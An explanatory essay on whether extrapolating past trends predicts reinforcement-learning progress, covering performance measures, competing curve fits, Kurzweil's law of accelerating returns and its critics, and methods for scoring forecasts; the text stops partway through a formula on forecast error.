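# Whether trend extrapolation predicts progress in reinforcement learning

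## What reinforcement learning progress is and how a trend is extended

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at backgammon and Go, robots have learned to walk, and since 2024 AI companies have used RL heavily to train language models to reason. People often forecast where the field will be in five or ten years by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to some measure of past progress and reading off later values. How well this works depends a good deal on which measure and curve the forecaster picks.

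### Learning by reward

When a program learns to play noughts and crosses, for example, the program is the *agent*, and the board and the opponent are its *environment*. Each mark it places is an *action*. A win brings a *reward* of 1, and a draw or a loss brings 0. The *policy* is the rule for choosing a move in every position, and learning means improving that rule.

One textbook method gives the program a table that stores an estimate of the chance of winning from each position. Finished games have known values, 1 or 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. The program mostly moves to the position with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries a random move, since otherwise it would keep repeating the first decent sequence of moves it found. After each ordinary move, it shifts the earlier position's estimate a fraction of the way towards the later one's. If the fraction is one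 tenth, a position at 0.5 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.55. The next time play reaches that position from an earlier one at 0.5, the earlier one rises to 0.505. Over thousands of games, the effect of a win spreads back to the opening moves.

In *self-play*, the program plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does, and only computing power limits how many games it can play. Larger games, such as backgammon with its roughly 10^20 positions, have far too many positions to store in a table, so a neural network estimates the value of each position from its resemblance to others.

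According to *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, board games suit this kind of training because a computer can easily simulate the play and the measure of performance is clear-cut. Trials on a physical robot are slow and wear out the hardware, so researchers often train it in simulation and hope that the skill carries over. Someone also has to define a numerical score for good walking. With language models, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward may come from a checker that confirms a sum or runs a program's tests, or from people's ratings of the answers.

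A language model usually goes through RL after it has already learned from a vast body of text, so a rising score mixes progress from both stages of training. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) try to separate the two by treating a model's overall ability as its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning training. They date the start of reasoning training to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024.

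### What forecasters measure

Chess players use the Elo rating, and RL researchers have borrowed it. Only differences between ratings mean anything. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a lead of 198 to 206 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, with a draw counting as half a win. So a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The usual formula, for a lead of D points, is

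expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw decides the winner. A player's Elo rating is then a logarithm of their number of tickets, and every 400 points multiplies their odds of winning by ten. The number of tickets can grow without limit, so the Elo scale has no built-in ceiling, although a particular game may impose one. In noughts and crosses, for example, a program soon plays perfectly and cannot improve further. Win rate against a fixed opponent does have a ceiling. FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 1.00 once the lead passes 735 points, and beyond that, additional improvement hardly changes the win rate.

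Many video games have no opponent to rate, so researchers compare the program with a person. The human-normalised score is

(A − R) / (H − R),

where A is the agent's score, R the score of random play and H the score of a reference human. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values for Atari games. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5. An agent that scores 16.1 has covered half the distance and gets 50%; one that scores 300 gets 1,036%.

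On the scale where 100% is called human level, a score of 100% is well short of the best human play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on this scale and found a median of 4,400%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) follows the common reading that anything above 100% suggests superhuman ability, which is too generous. Single games can still have a hard limit. The best possible result in Pong, 21 points to nil, is 118%.

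Averaging over many games makes the problem worse, because a few games allow enormous scores. The mean for those same world records is 99,300%. Some researchers therefore count every score above 100% as 100%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports that the developers of the program Agent57 favoured this capped version because it draws attention to the games a program still plays badly. The cap also gives the measure a common maximum of 100%, which it otherwise lacks.

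Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can measure it by fixing the level and counting the experience needed, or by fixing the amount of experience and recording the score. The Atari 100K benchmark fixes the experience at 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The amount of experience needed can't fall below zero, and the score can't rise above its maximum if it has one.

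Success rate, the usual measure for robots, is the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot exceed 100%, and it can also miss improvement below the threshold for success. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a running task for a simulated humanoid robot in which random behaviour earns about 2 points and success requires at least 700. A policy could improve from 100 points to 690 on this task and still have a success rate of zero.

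A measure with a ceiling, such as success rate, is often closely related to one without a ceiling, such as the length of task an agent can complete. In a simple model that Fogelson and colleagues describe, a task consists of independent steps and one error ruins it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. If its error rate halves, its success rate on the ten-step task rises only to 95%, but the length of task it completes half the time doubles to 138 steps. With further halvings, the success rate levels off near 100% while the length keeps doubling. When that length is expressed as the time a person would need for the task, it is called the *time horizon*, now a common measure for AI agents.

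### Five points, several curves

A straight line adds the same amount every year. An exponential multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. An S-curve, usually the logistic curve, begins much like an exponential, then flattens towards a ceiling. A hyperbola's doubling time keeps shrinking, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

Take an invented test with no known top mark, on which the best system scored 20, 22, 24, 27 and 29 in five successive years. With t for the number of years since the first score, all of these formulas fit:

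| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scores | | 20 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 29 | | | |
| Straight line | 19.8 + 2.3t | 19.8 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 29.0 | 38 | 47 | 66 |
| Exponential | 20 × 1.1^t | 20.0 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 43 | 63 | 135 |
| S-curve, ceiling 60 | 60 / (1 + 2e^(−0.16t)) | 20.0 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 39 | 46 | 55 |
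| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 100 / (1 + 4e^(−0.125t)) | 20.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 40 | 53 | 75 |
| Hyperbola | 250 / (12.5 − t) | 20.0 | 21.7 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 56 | 500 | none |

Every curve fits all five scores to within 0.7 of a point. By year 8 the hyperbola has diverged, but the other four curves are still within five points of each other, so a forecaster who checked then would struggle to choose between them. By year 20 those four range from 55 to 135, and the hyperbola has no meaningful value because it went to infinity at year 12.5. If the test had a maximum score of 100, a forecaster could immediately rule out the hyperbola and the exponential, which passes 100 by year 17. The forecaster would have to learn that maximum from the test itself, since it can't be inferred from the five scores.

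The two S-curves are the pair to look at. One turns from speeding up to slowing down just after year 4 and the other around year 11, and the data cannot separate them. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. The logistic curve obeys

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y,

where k is the growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small next to L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = ky, an exponential. Early points therefore fix k and carry almost no trace of L. Three perfectly exact values would in principle determine a logistic curve, but a little noise spoils that, and real processes need not be logistic anyway. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling; below that height, not even infinitely many perfect measurements would reveal where the ceiling is. In practice, they find,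 fitted S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present, whenever the present happens to be. Forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil production have had this trouble for decades.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 models from the same data and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. A logistic curve levels off at twice the height of its turning point. An exponential that matched it in June 2025 and doubled every seven months would pass that ceiling by January 2026, so the two forecasts diverge within months. The S-curve had the smaller error, but that error was measured on the same points used to fit the curve, and Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible.

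The most famous hyperbolic extrapolation dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia. The curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026, a date reached only recently. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts that by the formula it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The curve tracked the real numbers into the 1990s, although it had to fail eventually. The exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's real error bound was five and a half years either way, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The forecast fails even with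 that margin, because doubling times have grown longer. Some forecasts of AI systems that help to build their successors are also hyperbolic, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

### Inputs, scores and events

A forecast about RL may concern an input to training, such as money or compute (the amount of calculation). It may also concern a score on a fixed test or the date of an event, such as a program beating the world champion. People easily confuse these kinds of forecast. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that technology speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. Much of the evidence for it concerns inputs, while the predictions that attract attention are mostly about events.

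In computer chess, ratings rose roughly linearly while compute grew exponentially. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019. Most of these searched through possible moves under hand-written rules and did not learn by reward, but the record spans six decades. Compute grew by 38% a year, and ratings rose by 37.6 Elo points a year. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. At 38% annual growth, compute rises tenfold about every seven years, so the chess figure works out to about 34 points a year, most of the 37.6-point annual rise.

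The reason is that each additional move ahead multiplies the number of positions to evaluate. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. Exponential growth in hardware therefore increases search depth at a steady rate. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives the same explanation for the nearly linear rise from about 1500 points in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011.

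It is less clear how much of the 242 points is due to compute. Algorithms improved over the same years, and comparing ratings with compute alone will attribute to compute the gains from anything else that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues mention a finding that a modern chess algorithm on a 1994 desktop processor would have played at Kasparov's level.

Whether a trend is linear also depends partly on the units. A gain of 37.6 Elo points a year raises the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 24% a year, so the same six decades of chess progress form a straight line in Elo, an exponential in odds and an S-curve in win rate. For AI in general, *From AGI to ASI* says that exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. The rate of improvement also depends on how fast compute grows. If chess compute grew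 by only 10% a year, the relation that Thompson and colleagues found would yield 10 points a year.

To predict when an event will happen, forecasters must also estimate the threshold at which it occurs, and they can get that wrong. At a gain of 37.6 rating points a year, someone who misjudges the strength needed to beat the chess champion by 200 points will miss the date by more than five years, even if the trend holds perfectly. IBM's Deep Blue team estimated that a tenfold increase in speed added about 200 points, and used this to plan the hardware they needed to beat Kasparov. Their target was unusually clear-cut because the champion had a rating on the same scale and the rules of chess determined who won. There is no such numerical threshold for robots doing the housework, and the date also depends on what the robots cost and whether anyone buys them.

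## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its critics

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early systems for reading printed text and recognising speech. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and cannot tell which is which. Two years later Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the reasoning behind such dates. He argued that most forecasters go wrong by assuming that progress will continue at its present speed. He thought the speed was doubling every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Doubling every ten years gives nearly 15,000, but Kurzweil also expected the doubling to speed up.)

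### Feedback and successive S-curves

The law starts from positive feedback, in which each generation of tools helps people make the next. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) gives the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in much of the detail. Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to biological evolution, where DNA provided a record of earlier experiments and later stages took less time. Of the two examples, computing has the better data.

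Kurzweil expects each technology to follow an S-curve and eventually stop improving. As it nears its limit, investment moves to a successor that starts a new S-curve, and these successive curves together form the long exponential. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors were already selling in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes.

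Kurzweil counts five such technologies, or *paradigms*, in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreaking, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

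Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on each of 49 machines. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic vertical axis, where steady exponential growth would have made a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and called this *double exponential* growth.

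### Deriving the curve

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = aW.

He then assumes that computers help to produce knowledge, so that the stock grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = bV.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the solution is

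W = W₀e^(abt),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The doubling time is 0.69/(ab), which never changes. Feedback between knowledge and computing power therefore gives an ordinary exponential.

To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil adds N, the amount spent on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Setting N to 1 at the start, N = e^(gt). More computers now contribute to knowledge each year, so

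dW/dt = bNV = ab·e^(gt)·W.

The growth rate was ab before and is now ab·e^(gt), which keeps rising. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

a true double exponential. It becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, unlike the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population. (The second solution that Kurzweil prints is a slip. It simplifies to an exponential in t², which grows more slowly than his own equations imply.)

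Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects, so a better circuit and a better processor layout together give more than the sum of their gains. The second is more doubtful, since it requires each calculation to add as much knowledge as the last one did, however much people already know. If it instead took four times the computing power to double the speed of discovery, then with constant spending dW/dt would be proportional to √W, and knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time. The feedback would remain, but the doubling time would lengthen every year.

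Kurzweil fitted the 20th-century data with

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This curve has a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. But Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the actual doubling time at about sixteen months, and reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. The 2001 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. Thirteen doublings in eighteen years is still remarkable growth, but it fits an ordinary exponential and shows no sign of the predicted acceleration.

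Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* finds a larger gap, with computing per $1,000 in 2023 a hundredfold below the forecast on Kurzweil's own data. That comparison is less reliable because Kurzweil's figures for 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. This difference in units could explain much of the gap. Comparing growth since 2005 avoids most of this problem and gives a shortfall of about twentyfold.

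### From cheap computing to skilled machines

A forecast about RL needs several more steps, and each has a premise of its own.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Computing keeps getting cheaper | A successor is ready when each technology nears its limit, and someone pays to develop it |
| A cheap computer matches the raw processing speed of a brain | The estimate of how much calculation a brain does is roughly right |
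| The computer runs software that can learn many things | Someone has found a method that turns calculation into ability |
| The software learns a particular task by reward | The reward reflects what people want, and the system can get enough experience |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He argued that errors in the estimate hardly mattered, since a brain that did a thousand times more calculation than he thought would delay the date by only nine years, and a billionfold error would delay it by about 24. These delays are short only because his doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at sixteen months, they would be 13 and 40 years. The estimate could also be too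 high. Kurzweil mentions a suggestion by the roboticist Hans Moravec that an efficient simulation might need a thousand times less calculation than the neurons it imitates.

Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2001 he preferred to get the software by copying the brain. He expected that by around 2030 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and map every connection. He also thought people might train large neural networks to understand language.

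Kurzweil's 2024 account gives the main role to neural networks. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer network, told him that adding layers would overcome its weaknesses. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea, and for decades many-layered networks needed more computing power and data than anyone could practically supply. Between 1969 and 2016 the computing power that a dollar bought rose about 2.8 billion-fold, and by the mid-2010s the method worked. This is good evidence that cheaper computing can make an old idea practical. But someone extending the price curve in 1969 could have foreseen the cheap hardware without foreseeing that it would make neural networks work, and most researchers had given up on them.

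Kurzweil's argument involves RL only at its last step, and cheap computing helps some kinds of RL much more than others. It lets a Go program play more games against itself, but it does not speed up a physical robot's trials. Kurzweil lists Go among the achievements that came sooner than experts expected, but Go is a poor guide to tasks that can't easily be simulated.

### Milestones and ceilings

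Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came from Theodore Modis, a forecaster who became the book's most persistent critic. Modis thinks he may have fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). His data were dates of milestones such as the invention of writing, and the gaps between them get much shorter towards the present.

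The choice of milestones largely determines this result. If someone picks one landmark from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes that ends today. Someone in the year 1500 could have drawn the same line ending in 1500. Real lists are less artificial, but people know far more about recent events and tend to include more of them. The milestones add little to Kurzweil's best defence, which is his data on computing, since anyone can look up the speed and price of a machine.

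Modis shares the reliance on milestones but draws the opposite conclusion. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists 14 of them, from the domestication of fire to AI. He treats them as equally important and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then proportional to

1 / (years until the next milestone).

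The first gap is 400,000 years and the last, from the Internet to AI, is 28 years. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve, the derivative of a logistic, to these values and finds that it peaks between the Internet and AI. He expects the next milestone around 2050 and suggests that the pace of change may soon begin to fall.

The fit is close but weak evidence of a peak. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the pace had not begun to fall in the data. The peak lies just beyond the last fitted point, which is the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in fitted S-curves. The result also depends on which milestones are included. Adding smartphones, dated to 2007, would split the final 28-year gap into gaps of 12 and 16 years. Modis acknowledges that the choice of milestones is subjective and has looked for support in lists by Nobel laureates and other scientists.

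Modis's earlier forecasts allow a rough check. An exponential fitted to the older milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve predicted one around 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed that none of the first three had appeared and took this as confirmation that there would be no Singularity, Kurzweil's term for a period of change too rapid for unaided people to follow. But in 2026 he dated the AI milestone to 2023. By that list, the exponential predicted too many milestones and the logistic curve was about ten years late. The check is weakened because Modis both makes the forecasts and decides what counts as a milestone.

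In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on milestones. He says every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of some S-curve. He calculates that growth starts to look explosive no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, after which the total can grow only about eightfold.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, and has said that he and Modis disagree only about how long that will take. He thinks the physical limits of computing will not matter this century. We cannot tell who is right from the early part of the curve. Even if Kurzweil is right about the physical limits, someone still has to build each successor technology on time. A ten-year wait between technologies might look like a small kink in a century of data plotted on a logarithmic axis, but would still ruin a ten-year forecast.

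### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which argued that software would hold AI back even if hardware kept improving. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that to build software with human-level ability, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the *complexity brake*. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find.

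Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. He also answered the complexity brake, arguing that the genome holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant. The brain's initial design therefore fits into perhaps 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time, and the rest of its complexity comes from repeating the same patterns and from experience. This is a fair point about how much information there is to find, but a much weaker guide to how long finding it will take, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to decipher.

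AI companies built capable language models without a detailed understanding of the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience did not stop them. They did not use the tiny brain-mapping robots Kurzweil had described. Kurzweil now emphasises that neural networks can solve problems that nobody understands, unlike older programs made of hand-written rules. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways and a hundred rules in more than 10^30, and eventually each correction causes more than one new fault. Complexity did halt the rule-based approach, and researchers got past it by switching to neural networks. That fits Kurzweil's account of successive paradigms quite well, except that neural networks had already spent decades short of money and computing power.

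Progress can also slow because each improvement is harder to achieve than the last. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) describes a hypothetical technology in which each extra 1% of performance is ten times harder to achieve than the one before. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, it takes about four and a half years to grow tenfold, so exponential growth in computing would add only 1% of performance in each such period. Elo ratings in computer chess rose in much the same way, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute.

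Skepticblog uses the example of speech recognition, where gains in accuracy had been getting smaller. Kurzweil had used it in 2001 as evidence that software improves exponentially. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of a speech-recognition program fell from $5,000 to $50 and its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. His table rates accuracy only as "poor", "fair" or "good". Price and vocabulary can improve exponentially while gains in accuracy shrink, but someone who wanted to know when dictation software would replace typists needed the accuracy figures.

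### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined the research effort behind Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing far less to the growth rate.

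This fits poorly with Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate is proportional to N, the resources devoted to the work. If N stands for researchers, an 18-fold increase should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. The comparison is loose because Kurzweil defined N as spending on computation, but it suggests that his second assumption is wrong and that the extra effort went into offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

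A defender of the law can reply that the transistor count kept doubling, and that Kurzweil always expected investment to rise. This reply may be enough for a forecast a few years ahead, but it runs into a problem over several decades because the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population indefinitely. Machines that do research could remove that limit, but a forecaster who relies on them has assumed much of the AI progress that the trend was supposed to predict.

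### Which height brings which event

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a trend that continues perfectly may not tell anyone when something will happen. It grants that a line which has been steady for many years often stays steady for another year or two, but it is hard to know what a given point on the line means in practice. For example, *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, has fallen along a fairly smooth line. Yet nobody knew in advance what perplexity a model would need to play chess at a given level, and researchers had to train the model to find out.

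The objection is weaker where people have already measured how the trend relates to the result, as Deep Blue's designers had. Kurzweil's own chess forecast benefited from the same clear target. The objection is strongest for things no machine has yet done, which are usually the ones people want dates for. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second marks the point on his curve where a cheap computer has the processing speed of a brain, but he agrees that such a computer might do nothing intelligent.

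In the 2024 book, Kurzweil still predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity will arrive around 2045, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. Assessments of his other dated predictions vary with who does the scoring. To support the 2029 date, he cites Metaculus, a forecasting website whose consensus date for human-level AI matched his in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026. Those forecasters had moved their dates earlier after seeing unexpectedly good AI systems, so their agreement is only weak support for his reasoning about hardware. His date has not changed since 1999, even though the doubling time he gives for computing has lengthened from a year to sixteen months. If the date followed from the curve, it should have moved several years later, unless human-level AI also turned out to need less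 computing than he had thought.

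## How a trend forecast is judged

If a computer passes the Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but possibly by luck. Testing whether trend extrapolation works requires collecting many forecasts that others can check and comparing their errors with those of a much simpler method.

### Fixing the question in advance

Some predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, mention a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040 that leaves unclear what would count as one. They recommend restating such claims so that they can be proven false, although the restated version often rules out much less than the original seemed to.

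A forecaster in RL has to specify the test conditions as well as a score and a date. If the prediction is that a robot will reach a 90% success rate on some household test by the end of 2028, someone has to decide beforehand which version of the test counts, how many attempts the robot gets, how much computing it may use, and who scores the results. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats every test score as the joint result of the system and conditions like these. Costa had set out to forecast dates for AI milestones, but found that the public records couldn't support the forecast and audited them instead.

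A trend forecast needs a probability or an interval. A single predicted result of 90% will almost certainly be wrong by some amount, and nobody can tell whether an actual result of 80% should count as a miss. An interval from 75% to 95% is more useful if the forecaster also states the chance that it will contain the result. Over many forecasts, intervals with a stated chance of 80% should contain the result about 80% of the time.

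### Scoring a probability

The usual way to mark a stated probability is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a program will beat the human score in a certain game within a year, and a 70% chance that a robot will pass the household test. The program succeeds and the robot fails. The scores are

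(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49,

which average 0.265. Someone who said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did slightly worse than a person with no opinion. Most of the damage came from the robot. A forecast of 60% there would have brought the average down to 0.20.

Glenn Brier was a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something they didn't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, argued that this one gives them no reason to. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

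(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Somebody who believes the chance is 70% but says 100% to sound confident should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21. (Brier counted the gap for rain and the gap for no rain separately, so his own figures are twice as large. The ones below are halved to match the modern scale.)

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The two forecasts about the program and the robot are too few to test this. Together they imply 1.5 successes on average, and one success is as close to that as two would have been. Brier had 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave a chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. When they gave 80% or more, it rained only half the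 time, so they were badly overconfident about rain, although their forecasts were still informative.

Good calibration isn't enough. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. That person would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.10. AI forecasters seldom leave records that anyone could score this way, although Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts of Atari scores and later checked them.

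### Beating a naive rival

A naive baseline is a method so simple that any real skill should beat it, such as forecasting 30% every time. For a trend, the two obvious baselines are predicting no change and predicting that last year's gain will repeat.

A forecast of no change is far too easy to beat in a field that is improving. Chess programs gained 37.6 rating points a year, so a ten-year forecast of no change would have been 376 points too low, and a forecast of any gain up to 750 points would have been closer. Repeating last year's gain is a fairer baseline, though a single unusual year can distort it.

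A forecast of "no change" is more reasonable when a quantity drifts without a steady direction. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested fixed language models on questions from different years and tried to predict each year's score from earlier ones. Using the latest score as the forecast gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all past scores. The models weren't improving, so this is evidence about how quickly old measurements become outdated, not about progress.

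Adding information to a trend forecast often helps less than one would expect. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million records of electronic components to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, such as memory speed. Models that also used twenty measures of the wider market, including competition between manufacturers, forecast no better than models that used only the history of the best products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used past data to test *Wright's law*, which relates a product's cost to the total number ever made. The law was only slightly more accurate than a plain trend over time, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

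A trend forecast can also be judged against expert forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from experts and from trend models with the actual costs of energy technologies in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges contained the actual costs more often. This is good evidence for trend methods over expert opinion. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so a forecaster could have beaten the experts and still planned for prices that were too high.

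### Checking against later data

A curve with enough adjustable parameters will closely fit any set of points, including the random noise in them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's exponential isn't rigorous because their model has more adjustable parameters.

A *hindcast* avoids the problem by hiding the later data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) sorted language models by release date into four groups. It fitted a curve to the earliest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. Across six tests, a summary of a model's results on other tests predicted its score best, followed in order by an Elo rating, training compute and release date. But the summary is harder to use than the date in a forecast five years ahead, because the future model's other test results would have to be forecast too.

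A hindcast can also cover a period in which methods changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put language models on a common scale of ability and extended the trend line through the best ones. A forecast from the data up to autumn 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. It would have been fairly close even though all the later record-setters were reasoning models, which were trained differently from earlier models. However, this is only one hindcast over a short period, and anyone who designs a test after the event already knows roughly how things turned out.

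### How quickly errors grow

The most thorough hindcasts concern the cost of ordinary technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost histories for things like transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They wanted to know how large an error to expect when forecasting each distance into the future.

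They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K, the yearly volatility. The same equation can describe the logarithm of a performance measure, with μ positive. The equation is a random walk, so each year starts from wherever the last one ended, even after a bad year. If costs instead followed a straight line with noise around it, we would expect them to return to the old path.

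Farmer and Lafond forecast τ years ahead by averaging the past m yearly changes and repeating that average τ times. The average depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. The method is therefore only slightly more complex than repeating last year's gain.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and over τ years they add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also imperfect, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats this mistake every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Together the error variance is

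K²(τ + τ²/m).

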